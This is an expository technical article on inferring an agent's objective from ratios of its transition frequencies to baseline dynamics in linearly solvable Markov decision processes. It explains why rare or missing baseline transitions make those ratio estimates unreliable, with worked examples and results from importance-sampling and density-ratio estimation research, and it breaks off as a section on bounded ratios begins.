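# Inferring an agent's objective from transition ratios when the baseline rarely makes the same transitions

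## How an agent's transitions can reveal its objective

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces the inverse problem to work by Rudolf Kalman on optimal control in 1964 and by Stuart Russell in 1998. Roboticists use inverse reinforcement learning to teach robots skills that an expert can demonstrate but cannot easily program. Neuroscientists use it to study which cost function the nervous system minimises when a person moves.

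One branch of the field infers an agent's objective by comparing records of how a system moves under the agent's control and how it moves without purposeful control, then looking for the moves the agent makes more often. If a traveller takes a turning nine times in ten and a random walker would take it once in ten thousand, something the traveller wants presumably lies down that road. But a capable agent spends its time on moves that the random walker hardly ever makes, so the ratio of the agent's frequency to the walker's is hard to measure, and sometimes undefined because the walker never makes the move.

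A state is everything about a situation that affects what happens next, such as the angle and angular velocity of a motor-driven pendulum or the position of the pieces in a board game. A transition is a step from one state, x, to the next, y. At every step the agent receives a reward, a number that may be negative (control engineers reverse the sign and call it a cost). Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, so with γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value function V(x) is the total discounted future reward that the agent can expect from state x. A problem of this kind is called a Markov decision process if the next state depends only on the present state and action.

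An agent's behaviour reflects value more directly than reward, because an agent will cross an unpleasant state to reach a good one. But behaviour does not uniquely determine either. If the reward is zero everywhere, every way of behaving is optimal, so zero reward is consistent with any record of behaviour. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, point out that a generic Markov decision process has a continuum of reward functions for which the same behaviour is optimal. Narrowing the candidates requires a further assumption, which the comparison with a baseline introduces.

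The baseline dynamics b(y|x) are the system's transition probabilities without the agent's purposeful control. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, calls them passive dynamics. On a graph they would usually be a random walk, and in a physical system a noisy drift under gravity and friction. The controlled dynamics π(y|x) are the transition probabilities when the agent acts. Where no natural passive behaviour exists, an observer can construct a baseline. Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, does this by averaging the system's transitions over actions picked uniformly at random, and adds that the choice of b is arbitrary in theory.

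### The linearly solvable model

In an ordinary Markov decision process the agent picks an action from a menu, and the action fixes the odds of the next state. Todorov, who first presented his alternative in 2006, dropped the menu. In a linearly solvable Markov decision process the agent picks the transition probabilities themselves. It can reshape them freely among the states that the baseline can reach, but it pays a price for moving away from the baseline, and the price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

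KL(π‖b) = Σ_y π(y|x) ln[ π(y|x) / b(y|x) ]

The fraction inside the logarithm is a density ratio, which is the probability of an outcome under one distribution divided by its probability under another. Here, the agent's probability is always divided by the baseline's. The natural logarithm of this ratio, the log-ratio, is measured in nats. One nat is a factor of e, about 2.72, so a log-ratio of 2.3 nats means that the agent makes the transition about ten times as often as the baseline. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the transitions that the agent makes. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

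Todorov illustrates the trade-off with a fair coin that has a cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. An agent that leaves the coin alone has an average cost of 0.5. Forcing tails every time removes that cost but adds a KL cost of ln 2, about 0.69. The total cost is lowest, at about 0.38, when the agent biases the coin so that heads comes up with probability 0.27. In general, the optimal behaviour in this model keeps some randomness even when full control is possible.

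For the general case, let q(x) be the part of the reward that depends only on the state. The whole reward for one step is then

r = q(x) − (1/β) KL(π‖b)

where β, the inverse temperature, sets the exchange rate between reward and nats. A large β makes control cheap, and the agent's transitions then respond sharply to differences in value. The value of a state is its own reward plus the best the agent can do from there, a relation known as the Bellman equation:

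V(x) = q(x) + max_π Σ_y π(y|x) { γV(y) − (1/β) ln[ π(y|x) / b(y|x) ] }

Maximisations of this sort usually call for a search. This one has an exact answer, by an argument that Todorov (2014), in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, sets out for the undiscounted case and that carries over with discounting. Write γV(y) as (1/β) ln exp(βγV(y)) and move it inside the logarithm. The sum becomes

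−(1/β) Σ_y π(y|x) ln{ π(y|x) / [ b(y|x) exp(βγV(y)) ] }

This would be a KL divergence with a minus sign in front, except that the quantity in square brackets does not add up to one over the possible next states. Dividing it by its own total repairs that. Call the total Z(x):

Z(x) = Σ_y b(y|x) exp(βγV(y))

The expression to maximise is now

(1/β) ln Z(x) − (1/β) KL( π ‖ b exp(βγV) / Z )

The agent's choice of π has no effect on the first term. The second can never rise above zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the optimal transition law is

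π(y|x) = b(y|x) exp(βγV(y)) / Z(x)

or, leaving out the normalising constant, π(y|x) ∝ b(y|x) exp(βγV(y)). The agent takes the baseline probabilities, multiplies each by an exponential of the value of the state it leads to, and rescales.

One more substitution gives the result on which everything else rests. With the KL term at zero, the Bellman equation reduces to V(x) = q(x) + (1/β) ln Z(x), so ln Z(x) = β[V(x) − q(x)]. Putting that into the transition law and taking logarithms yields

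(1/β) ln[ π(y|x) / b(y|x) ] = q(x) + γV(y) − V(x)

On the left, apart from β, stand two frequencies that an observer can in principle count. On the right stands the objective. (The word "linearly" in the model's name refers to something else. In undiscounted problems the Bellman equation becomes linear after an exponential change of variable, which makes it fast to solve. With discounting it stays nonlinear, as both Todorov and Uchibe note, but the identity does not depend on that.)

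Todorov sketched this inverse use in the 2009 paper, as the eighth of nine applications. He and Dvijotham first developed it fully a year later. They took the baseline as known and fitted the value function to the agent's transitions by maximum likelihood, without computing the ratio. Uchibe, working at first with Kenji Doya in 2014, set out to estimate the ratio itself from data.

### A state with one rare way out

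Suppose a system is in state x, and its next state is either a goal or somewhere else. The system reaches the goal once in ten thousand tries without control, but nine times in ten when the agent controls it.

| Next state | Baseline probability | Agent probability | Density ratio | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 9,000 | 9.1 |
| Elsewhere | 0.9999 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.3 |

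The identity holds for each row, with the same q(x) and the same V(x). Subtracting the second row from the first removes both, and what remains is the scaled difference in value between the two destinations:

βγ[ V(goal) − V(elsewhere) ] = 9.1 − (−2.3) = 11.4

The average log-ratio is 0.9 × 9.1 − 0.1 × 2.3, or about 8.0 nats, which is the KL divergence from the baseline at this state. The agent incurs a penalty equal to this divergence divided by β each time it passes through the state.

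The 11.4 nats is the log of the ratio between the agent's odds of reaching the goal, 9 to 1, and the baseline's, 1 to 9,999. Raising the baseline odds to even accounts for 9.2 nats, and going from even odds to nine in ten accounts for the other 2.2. So roughly four fifths of the inferred value gap reflects how rare the goal is under the baseline, and only the rest reflects how reliably the agent reaches it. An observer who put the baseline probability at 0.001 instead of 0.0001 would lower the estimate by 2.3 nats, which is more than the 2.2 nats separating an agent that reaches the goal half the time from one that reaches it nine times in ten.

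### How a classifier produces a ratio

In practice an observer doesn't have such a table, only samples from the agent and from the baseline. One could estimate each distribution from its own samples and then take the ratio. Following earlier statistical work, Uchibe argues that estimating the ratio directly is in many cases easier than estimating a density, and uses a classifier to do so.

Mix the two piles together, and keep a label on each sample that records its origin. Then train a classifier to guess the label. Wherever the agent's samples are denser than the baseline's, a good classifier should lean towards "agent", and the amount by which it leans carries the information. Let N_π be the number of agent samples and N_b the number of baseline samples. Bayes' rule gives

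π(x) / b(x) = (N_b / N_π) × Pr(agent | x) / Pr(baseline | x)

The last fraction is the odds that the classifier assigns to "agent". The factor in front corrects for unequal numbers of agent and baseline samples. If there are ten times as many baseline samples as agent samples, even odds mean that x is ten times as likely under the agent as under the baseline.

Logistic regression suits the purpose because it works with log-odds from the start. It computes some function f(x), which can be a deep neural network, and turns the result into a probability by the formula 1/(1 + exp(−f(x))). Training adjusts f so that the classifier gives high probability to the true labels, with a small penalty on large network weights. The log-odds are then f(x) itself, and the log-ratio follows at once:

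ln[ π(x) / b(x) ] = f(x) + ln(N_b / N_π)

If both piles in the running example contain equally many transitions out of x, an ideal classifier would give a transition to the goal a 9,000/9,001 probability of being the agent's, which is log-odds of 9.1, as in the table. For a transition elsewhere, the probability would be about 0.09 and the log-odds −2.3. A probability of 0.999 is nearly as good as 0.9999 for guessing which pile a transition came from, but the corresponding ratios are about 1,000 and 10,000.

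### Uchibe's two classifiers

The identity concerns the probability of y given x. Samples come as pairs (x, y), however, and an agent differs from a baseline in where it spends its time as well as in where it goes next. A classifier that compares pairs picks up both differences:

ln[ π(x,y) / b(x,y) ] = ln[ π(x) / b(x) ] + ln[ π(y|x) / b(y|x) ]

Uchibe therefore trains one classifier on the states x alone, which estimates the first term on the right. Call its output f(x). A second classifier works on the pairs, and its design is the heart of the method. A free-form network could learn to separate the pairs perfectly well, but its output would be a single number with no division into reward and value. Uchibe instead builds the log-odds of the second classifier out of the identity:

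f(x) + R(x) + γU(y) − U(x)

Here R and U are networks that each take in a state. R stands for βq, the scaled reward, and U stands for βV, the scaled value function. The formula applies U to both the state the transition leaves and the state it enters, and it depends on the next state y only through U. Training the second classifier on the labels adjusts R and U together, and after training they are the estimates of βq and βV.

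Uchibe's procedure does not require solving a reinforcement learning problem, whereas most earlier methods guess a reward, solve a full reinforcement learning problem to find the optimal behaviour for it, compare that behaviour with the data, and repeat with a revised guess. It needs no model of the environment, because the baseline enters only through samples, and it works from separate transitions, while many rival methods need whole trajectories. It does not need the agent's actions either, though a version of the identity also holds when they are recorded. Uchibe gives this version in the lecture slides *確率推論による順・逆強化学習* ("Forward and inverse reinforcement learning by probabilistic inference"), replacing V(y) with the expected value of the next state after the action.

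The first classifier is unnecessary when both piles contain the same starting states in the same proportions, because then π(x) = b(x) and f(x) is zero. An experimenter can arrange this by returning to each state the agent visited and taking a random action from there, as Uchibe did in tests on Atari games. This requires control of the environment, so it is not possible for an observer who can only watch the agent.

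### What perfect data leave open

Even an observer who knows every π(y|x) and b(y|x) exactly, without sampling error, cannot infer everything about the agent's objective.

The inverse temperature β is the most important of them. The networks R and U estimate βq and βV, and Uchibe does not estimate β separately. It cannot be estimated from the transitions, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves each transition probability unchanged. In the running example, the discounted value gap γ[V(goal) − V(elsewhere)] is 11.4 if β is 1 and 1.14 if β is 10. An agent with a mild preference and a small penalty for departing from the baseline behaves exactly like one with a strong preference and a large penalty. The observer can still infer the signs and relative sizes of the value gaps, and so can learn that an agent values one outcome three times as far above the alternative as another. The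 transitions do not show how much of something else the agent would give up for either outcome.

Dvijotham and Todorov claim that in this model the behaviour determines the cost and value functions uniquely, whereas in the generic case a continuum of them fits the same behaviour. There is a small exception, because adding a constant c to the value of every state and (1 − γ)c to the reward of every state leaves the right-hand side of the identity unchanged. This is harmless, since a bonus received in every state doesn't change any choice. A more practical limitation is that transitions out of a single state reveal little. The two rows of the table fix the difference in value between the destinations, but separating the reward of x from its value requires transitions into x from other states, where V(x) is the value of a destination.

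The inference so far takes the baseline b as given. If b is unknown, the identity places no restriction on the objective, because the observed behaviour is optimal for any value function V if the baseline is proportional to π(y|x) exp(−βγV(y)). For example, an observer who believed that the uncontrolled system reached the goal nine times in ten would conclude that the agent was indifferent to it. Kohjima, Matsubayashi and Sawada (2017), in *Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Solvable MDP*, ran into a similar problem when they tried to estimate the cost and the transition probabilities together from observed behaviour, because the cost was no longer identifiable. They used a Bayesian method, which relies on prior assumptions to choose among costs that fit the data equally well. Uchibe's method does use baseline data, but its major limitation, according to Uchibe, is that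 its estimates of reward and value depend severely on which baseline dataset is used.

### Agents that do more than reweight

In the model, the ratio always exists. Todorov forbids the agent from making any transition that has probability zero under the baseline, because the KL divergence would otherwise be undefined. He sees an added benefit in this rule, which also prevents the agent from jumping straight to its goal or doing what is physically impossible. Under this condition, as Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) write in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, anything the controller can accomplish could also have happened by accident, however small the probability. The agent multiplies baseline probabilities by positive numbers, so a probability of zero remains zero.

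Bounded values therefore give finite ratios. If the best and worst reachable next states differ in value by D, no density ratio can exceed exp(βγD), which is about 90,000 in the running example. The ratio also cannot exceed 1/b(y|x), because the agent's probability cannot exceed 1. This second bound is often lower. Here it is 10,000, and the actual ratio of 9,000 is already close to it. Improving the agent from nine successes in ten to certainty would raise the log-ratio for the goal only from 9.1 to 9.2. But as the probability of "elsewhere" approached zero, its log-ratio would fall and the inferred value gap would grow, both without limit. Under the model, any finite value gap therefore keeps the agent's probability of success below 1.

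A real agent may not satisfy these assumptions, and its effort may have nothing to do with KL divergence. The ratio would then still correctly compare transition frequencies, but the identity would no longer convert it into value. Todorov concedes that the model imposes structure. He does not think measuring effort by KL divergence is particularly restrictive, but he is more concerned by the requirement that control and noise be able to cause the same transitions.

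Dvijotham and Todorov answer the general complaint by converting ordinary decision problems into linearly solvable ones. They take the cost of each ordinary action and solve for a baseline and a state cost that give the action the same cost in both versions. They tested this on a grid world with obstacles, where the agent acted optimally for the ordinary problem and reached the neighbouring cell it aimed for with probability 0.9. The inferred behaviour's cost was 6% above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% above it on one of size 40, and the inferred value function was very similar to the true one. They don't guarantee similar results on other problems.

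The result gives some support for the form of the model but little information about rare transitions. The baseline in that test spread its probability evenly over at most eight neighbouring cells, so no ratio could exceed about 7. Dvijotham and Todorov also gave the algorithm the true visit frequencies instead of samples. Finally, the conversion uses action costs known in advance to construct a baseline that makes the costs match, whereas an observer of an unfamiliar agent has to use the baseline that already exists.

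That baseline may never make the agent's transitions. A player who moves at random will eventually try every legal move in a given chess position, but a robot arm with its motors off will never lift a box. When the agent makes transitions that have zero probability under the baseline, the problem is called missing support. A distribution's support is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability. The running example has a milder problem, thin overlap, in which the ratio exists but samples from the baseline rarely include the transitions that matter. If the baseline probability in that example were exactly 0 instead of 0.0001, and the agent's probability stayed at 0.9, no finite difference in value would satisfy the identity.

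## Why transitions that are rare under the baseline defeat ratio estimates

An observer who has only samples cannot tell a baseline probability of 0 from one of 0.0001. Suppose the observer in the running example records 1,000 uncontrolled transitions out of state x. The chance that none of them leads to the goal is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%, if the baseline probability is 0.0001, and 100% if it is 0. The observer will therefore probably see no transition to the goal in either case, even though the true ratio is 9,000 under thin overlap and does not exist under missing support.

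More data would eventually separate thin overlap from missing support. Under thin overlap, the goal appears in the baseline record sooner or later, and the estimate improves from then on. Under missing support, it never appears, and the observer can only keep raising a lower limit on the ratio, in proportion to the sample size. A baseline probability above 0.003 would produce 1,000 transitions without the goal less than one time in twenty, so after such a record the observer can be fairly confident that any ratio is at least 0.9/0.003, or 300. After a million transitions without the goal, the limit is 300,000.

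*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the same distinction in fields as different as ecology, climate science and reinforcement learning. Its formal test for thin overlap is whether the ratio is unbounded. The running example does not have thin overlap by this test, since neither of its ratios exceeds 9,000. But a bound of 9,000 is of little use with only 1,000 samples, so in practice the ratio has to be compared with the sample size.

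### What 1,000 baseline samples can show

The obvious estimate divides the agent's observed frequency by the baseline's. With 1,000 baseline samples, the baseline frequency is zero nine times in ten, which makes the estimate infinite. In most of the remaining cases the goal appears exactly once, which puts its baseline probability at 0.001 and the ratio at 900 instead of 9,000. Two appearances would give 450 and three would give 300, so no count gives the true ratio. The observer needs 10,000 baseline samples to make an estimate of 9,000 possible, and even then there is a 37% chance that the goal never appears.

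An accurate estimate requires many more samples. A count of rare events typically varies by about the square root of its expected value, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 sightings of the goal. At one sighting per 10,000 tries, that is a million baseline samples. The agent's side of the ratio needs far fewer, since 1,000 of its transitions are enough to estimate the 0.9 to within about 1%. Recording more of the agent's behaviour does not improve the estimate of the denominator.

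The objective depends on the logarithm of the ratio, which is less sensitive to estimation errors. Seeing the transition once in 1,000 tries makes the estimated ratio ten times too small, but the inferred value gap only a fifth too small. With 100,000 tries the typical error in the log-ratio is about 0.3 nats, which would be good enough for many purposes.

If the goal never appears in the baseline samples, the estimated ratio is infinite, and so is its logarithm. Statisticians often avoid zeros by adding 0.5 to the count of each outcome. With this correction, the ratio is about 1,800 if the goal is absent from 1,000 baseline samples, and about 180 if it is absent from 100. The baseline is the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes only from the number of samples.

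### Steps, states and whole trajectories

The ratio in the running example covers a single transition, but an observer can use two other ratios to compare longer stretches of behaviour. The state-visit ratio, π(x)/b(x), compares how often the agent and the baseline are in a given state. The trajectory ratio compares how likely each is to produce a whole sequence of states. For a Markov process, the trajectory ratio equals the ratio for the starting state multiplied by the ratios for each transition in the sequence.

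An Atari joystick allows 18 actions (nine positions, with or without the button). If each action leads with certainty to a different next state, a baseline that picks actions uniformly at random reaches each of these states with probability 1/18, so no agent can have a one-step ratio above 18, or 2.9 nats. Noisy outcomes would not raise this limit, because the agent's probability of reaching a state y is a weighted average, over the actions, of the probability that each leads to y. That average cannot exceed the sum of those probabilities, which is 18 times the baseline probability.

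Suppose, however, that winning the game takes one exact sequence of 20 actions. The baseline then wins once in 18²⁰ games, or about once in 10²⁵. An agent that always wins is 58 nats away from the baseline, although none of its moves has a log-ratio above 2.9.

In this game the state-visit ratio for the goal is as large as the trajectory ratio, because only one route leads there. When many routes lead to the same place, the state-visit ratio can be much smaller than the trajectory ratio. For example, suppose a walker in a city goes one block north or east at each of 20 steps. The baseline tosses a fair coin at every corner, while the agent always takes the same route to the corner ten blocks north and ten blocks east. The baseline almost never takes that route, but 184,756 routes end at that corner, so the baseline finishes there about 18% of the time.

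| | One step | Final state | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game with 18 actions and one winning sequence of 20 | 18 (2.9 nats) | about 10²⁵ (58 nats) | about 10²⁵ (58 nats) |
| Walk of 20 blocks by one fixed route | 2 (0.7 nats) | 5.7 (1.7 nats) | about 1 million (13.9 nats) |

The identity that links ratios to the objective needs only the one-step ratio. If an observer can put the system into any state that the agent visits, fewer than 2,000 random actions from each state are enough to estimate a ratio of 18 to within about 10%. Uchibe used this arrangement for Atari games. If the observer has to let the baseline play from the start, only one random game in 1.9 million gets through the first five winning moves. The ratio at the sixth move is still no larger than 18, but there are almost no baseline samples from which to estimate it.

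Uchibe's pair of classifiers has the same problem in another form. At the last winning move, the classifier that compares states must estimate a log-ratio of 54.9 nats, and the classifier that compares pairs of states must estimate 57.8. The information about the objective is in the difference, 2.9 nats. A 5% error in the state classifier's output is about that large, and it directly affects the estimates of reward and value.

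Missing support is a bigger problem over whole trajectories than in a single step. If the baseline cannot make one transition, the ratio fails for every trajectory that contains it. One such gap does not prove that the two distributions over trajectories are mutually singular, as Chen and colleagues conclude, because that would mean the baseline never produces any of the agent's trajectories. If the agent makes the transition the baseline cannot make nine times in ten, the baseline could still produce the remaining tenth of the agent's trajectories. But if the same gap recurs at every step, that fraction falls to one in 100,000 after five steps, so their conclusion soon becomes true for practical purposes.

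They also describe two continuous random motions with different noise strengths. The motions can occupy all the same states at any moment, but they share no trajectories, because one can always tell from a full path which noise strength produced it. The state-visit ratio is therefore well defined, but the trajectory ratio does not exist.

### Averages taken with a known ratio

Much of the theory of thin overlap comes from importance sampling, a method for estimating averages under one distribution from samples of another. In this setting, a statistician would have baseline samples, know the ratio exactly, and want to estimate the average of some quantity under the agent. The method weights each sample's value by the ratio and takes the mean, so samples the agent would produce more often than the baseline count for more.

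The weights average 1 in the long run, because multiplying b by π/b and summing over all transitions gives the total probability under π, which is 1. In the running example, a transition to the goal has a weight of 9,000 and a transition elsewhere has a weight of 0.1. Nine in ten batches of 1,000 samples contain no transition to the goal, so their average weight is 0.1. In most of the other batches, the average is 9.1. The average gets close to the correct value of 1 only when many batches are combined.

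The ratio's second moment, the average of its square under the baseline, measures this instability:

0.9²/0.0001 + 0.1²/0.9999 ≈ 8,100

The standard deviation of a single weight is therefore about 90, and estimating the average weight to within 10% takes about 810,000 samples. Over T steps whose ratios are independent and identically distributed under the baseline, the second moments multiply (Chen and colleagues). In the running example, the second moment over T steps is 8,100 to the power T, which is 66 million after two steps and about 3 × 10¹⁹ after five. A mild mismatch eventually causes the same problem, since a second moment of only 1.1 per step grows to about 14,000 after 100 steps.

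The second moment of the ratios can exaggerate the difficulty, because very large ratios dominate it, including those for outcomes that even the agent seldom produces. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, show that under certain conditions the KL divergence is a better guide, and that the required sample size is roughly exp(KL). A simple case suggests why. Suppose an event has probability p under the baseline, and an agent makes it happen every time but otherwise leaves the dynamics unchanged. Every outcome within the event then has a ratio of 1/p. The KL divergence is ln(1/p), and its exponential is 1/p, which is the average number of tries the baseline needs to produce the event once.

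Their main theorem assumes that the baseline can produce everything the agent does and that the statistician knows the ratio. Let L be the KL divergence of the agent from the baseline, and let t ≥ 0.

- With n = exp(L + t) samples, the expected absolute error in the average of a function f is at most ‖f‖ × { exp(−t/4) + 2√Pr(log-ratio > L + t/2) }. Here ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under the agent, and the probability refers to outcomes that the agent produces.
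- With n = exp(L − t) samples, the average weight reaches 1 − δ with probability at most exp(−t/2) + Pr(log-ratio ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ), for any δ between 0 and 1.

Both bounds include the probability that the log-ratio is far from its mean, so the threshold at exp(L) is sharp only if the agent's log-ratios cluster around L. They don't in a single step of the running example, where the log-ratio is either 9.1 or −2.3 and its mean is 8.0. The exponential of the KL divergence is about 2,900, but a sample of that size would still miss the goal three times in four.

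Over 100 independent steps, however, the total log-ratio averages 796 nats with a standard deviation of only 34. The theorem then gives a required sample size of exp(796), give or take some multiple of 34 in the exponent. A calculation from the variance would have given about exp(900). Neither sample size is feasible, but the two differ by a factor of roughly exp(100).

Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, drops the clustering condition and proves a lower bound on the number of samples needed. If the sample is smaller than exp[(KL − δ)/(1 + ε)]/(1 + ε), then with probability at least one half, either the average weight exceeds 1 by more than ε or the weighted estimate of the KL divergence is off by more than δ. In the running example, setting ε to 0.1 and δ to 1 nat gives a minimum of about 510 samples. Another form of the theorem uses the second moment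 and is stricter when that moment is finite. It requires about 6,000 samples to estimate the ratio's average under the agent to within 10%. Exceeding either minimum does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

*Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann et al., 2026) applies KL-based theory of this kind to rare events in noisy physical systems. In one example, which resembles an agent's passive dynamics, noise moves a two-variable system around a stable resting point, and the event is crossing a threshold. The event's estimated probability falls from 0.19 at the strongest noise to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³ at the weakest. With 100,000 trajectories at each noise level, direct sampling became unusable as the noise weakened, because almost no trajectories reached the event. An agent that made the event happen every time at the weakest noise, and changed nothing else, would have a KL divergence of about 466 nats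 from its baseline.

Li and colleagues also calculated how many samples are needed by two better samplers, which push the system towards the event. As the noise approached zero, the KL divergence and the relative sampling error gave the same growth rates for the required sample size, so the KL divergence does not always give a smaller sample size than the variance.

In the running example, the data usually don't show that the estimate has failed. When a batch contains no goal, every weight is 0.1, so the estimated standard error of their average is zero even though the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

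Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this weakness is general. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance very probably falls below that tolerance, and this size does not depend on how far apart the two distributions are. The sample size in their proof is impractically large, about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters only in principle. They also ran a test comparing the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin with the number for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Over sample sizes from one to a million, the estimated standard error was generally misleading and unstable.

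They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated batches, and trusting the result if the average is below about 0.01. But they also give a counterexample, in which the baseline spreads its probability evenly over many points and the target distribution puts about half of its probability on one of them. The running example is similar. In nine out of ten batches, the largest share is 0.001, which is below the threshold. The average over many batches would be about 0.09, which exceeds the threshold, but only because some of those batches would contain the goal.

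### Limits on estimating the ratio itself

Importance sampling starts from a known ratio, but an observer of an agent has to estimate it. If the observer knew the ratio, they could calculate the objective directly from the identity, without averaging. The theorems about averages describe how rarely baseline samples include the transitions the agent makes, but they do not bound the error of a ratio estimated from those samples.

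For that case, researchers often cite *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* by David McAllester and Karl Stratos, which first appeared in 2018. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) summarise its finding in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*: lower bounds on a KL divergence that rely on density ratios are tight only if the sample size is exponential in the divergence, measured in nats.

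An observer without prior assumptions cannot expect much better. Suppose a method takes N baseline samples and reports a lower limit on the KL divergence that is correct at least 95% of the time for any two distributions. If we replace the baseline with a mixture that behaves like the agent once in N draws on average and like the original baseline otherwise, no ratio against the mixture can exceed N, so the true KL divergence is at most ln N. But about 37% of the time, N draws from the mixture contain only original baseline behaviour, and the observer cannot detect the replacement. A method that reported more than ln N for the original baseline more than about 14% of the time would therefore be wrong about the mixture more than 5% of the time.

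With 1,000 samples the limit is 6.9 nats, which is less than the 8.0 nats of the running example. Certifying 20 nats would take about 500 million samples, and certifying the 58 nats of the game would take about 10²⁵. The limit applies to an observer who relies on samples alone, not to one who has good grounds for ruling out the mixture, such as knowledge of the physics of the uncontrolled system.

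Kitazawa (2024), in *Bounds on L_p Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions*, addresses the error in the ratio itself. The measure takes the absolute difference between the estimated and the true ratio, raises it to a power p, averages the result under the baseline and takes the p-th root. The theorem concerns data in a bounded region of d dimensions, with d at least 3. The estimator is a function whose slope nowhere exceeds K, trained on any of a broad family of losses, with training stopped early by checking against held-out data. For large samples of size N, the expected error is then at least about

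N^(−1/d) × { (1/Λ) exp[ ((p − 1)/p) KL(π‖b) − 1 ] − K × diameter of the region }

where Λ is a constant that limits how fast or slowly the log-ratio changes from point to point. For p = 2, the leading term grows as the exponential of half the KL divergence. For p = 1, the exponential growth disappears.

Taken literally, the lower bound covers no case. It requires the log-ratio at any two points to differ by at least a fixed fraction of the distance between them, so no two points can share a value. In a region of three or more dimensions, no continuous real-valued function can satisfy this, because it takes some value at least twice around any closed loop. The remaining support for the pattern comes from Kitazawa's experiments, which used five-dimensional data with KL divergences from 1 to 14 nats. The errors rose steeply with the divergence for p = 2 and p = 3, and mildly for p = 1.

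Even a sound bound of this form would have weaker implications for inferring objectives than it seems to. If an estimator always came within 10% of the true ratio, its error for p = 2 would still grow exponentially with the KL divergence, because a 10% error is 0.9 when the ratio is 9 and 900 when the ratio is 9,000. But the observer infers the objective from the log-ratio, which would never be off by more than about 0.1 nats.

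### Why an accurate classifier can give a useless ratio

The classifier method does have a guarantee. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022) explains that the log-ratio minimises the logistic loss when the samples from both distributions are large. With equal numbers of samples, each agent sample adds ln(1 + exp(−h)) to the loss and each baseline sample adds ln(1 + exp(h)), where h is the classifier's output at that point. A small increase in h lowers the loss on the agent's samples and raises it on the baseline's, and at the correct value of h these two changes cancel.

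The balance depends on a few samples. With 1,000 transitions each from the agent and the baseline in the running example, an ideal classifier guesses a transition's origin correctly about 95% of the time. A classifier that puts the ratio for the goal at 90,000 instead of 9,000 makes the same guesses, so it is equally accurate.

The loss also barely distinguishes the exaggerated ratio from the true one. The exaggerated ratio lowers the total loss on the agent's 900 or so transitions to the goal by 0.09. A baseline transition to the goal would add 2.3 more to the loss under the exaggerated ratio than under the true one, but such a transition occurs only about once in ten batches, so the average increase is 0.23. On average, then, the true ratio's loss is lower by 0.14 nats, equivalent to odds of 1.15 to 1, from a sample of 2,000. In the nine batches in ten that contain no baseline transition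 to the goal, the exaggerated ratio has the lower loss, and raising the classifier's output for the goal always lowers the loss further.

Rhodes and colleagues call this failure the density-chasm problem, and they built a very simple test to isolate it. One distribution is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a width (standard deviation) of 0.000001, and the other is a Gaussian with a width of 1. Both are centred on zero. The true log-ratio of narrow to wide is a downward parabola:

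13.8 − c x², with c about 5 × 10¹¹

Rhodes and colleagues supplied the height of the parabola and estimated only c, by trying a grid of values. So the model had the right form, and the search could not get stuck. Even with 10,000 samples from each distribution, the value of c that minimised the loss was far from the true one.

Nearly all the narrow Gaussian's samples lie within a few millionths of zero. Among 10,000 samples from the wide Gaussian, the closest to zero is typically about 0.0001 away, a hundred times the narrow Gaussian's width. Any parabola that crosses from positive to negative somewhere in this gap separates the two sets almost perfectly, so the data do little to determine where in the gap it should cross.

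Inside the gap, at a distance of 0.00001 from zero, the true log-ratio is −36 nats, so a sample found there would almost certainly have come from the wide Gaussian. A parabola a hundred times too flat gives about +13 nats at the same point, which would mean the sample almost certainly came from the narrow one. The classifier's accuracy on the existing samples does not reveal this error, because no samples from either distribution fall in the gap.

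More data helped very slowly. Over the range that Rhodes and colleagues tested, multiplying the sample size by a constant factor reduced the error by only a constant amount. Two other common loss functions failed in the same way, so the logistic loss is not to blame. (Their own remedy, which splits the ratio into smaller steps, copes with the same test.)

From experiments of this kind, they conclude that a single classifier typically works while the KL divergence is below about 20 nats and is often severely inaccurate above that. This figure is a rule of thumb rather than a safe limit, because the point of failure depends on the sample size and the problem. In the test with two Gaussians, 10,000 samples were already too few at a KL divergence of only 13.3 nats. In another of their tests, with 100,000 training samples of correlated Gaussian variables, the single-ratio estimate became severely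 inaccurate above 20 nats.

Rhodes and colleagues note that two distributions over high-dimensional data can be hundreds of nats apart. They used a single classifier to estimate the ratio between the distribution of handwritten digit images and a Gaussian fitted to those images. By their three estimates, the resulting model of the digits scored between 1.96 and 2.01 bits per dimension, where lower is better. The Gaussian alone scored 2.01, so the estimated ratio added almost nothing.

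## Estimating a bounded ratio instead

Some statisticians argue that a stable estimate of a slightly different quantity is better than an unstable estimate of the right one. They replace the density ratio with a related ratio that cannot become large.

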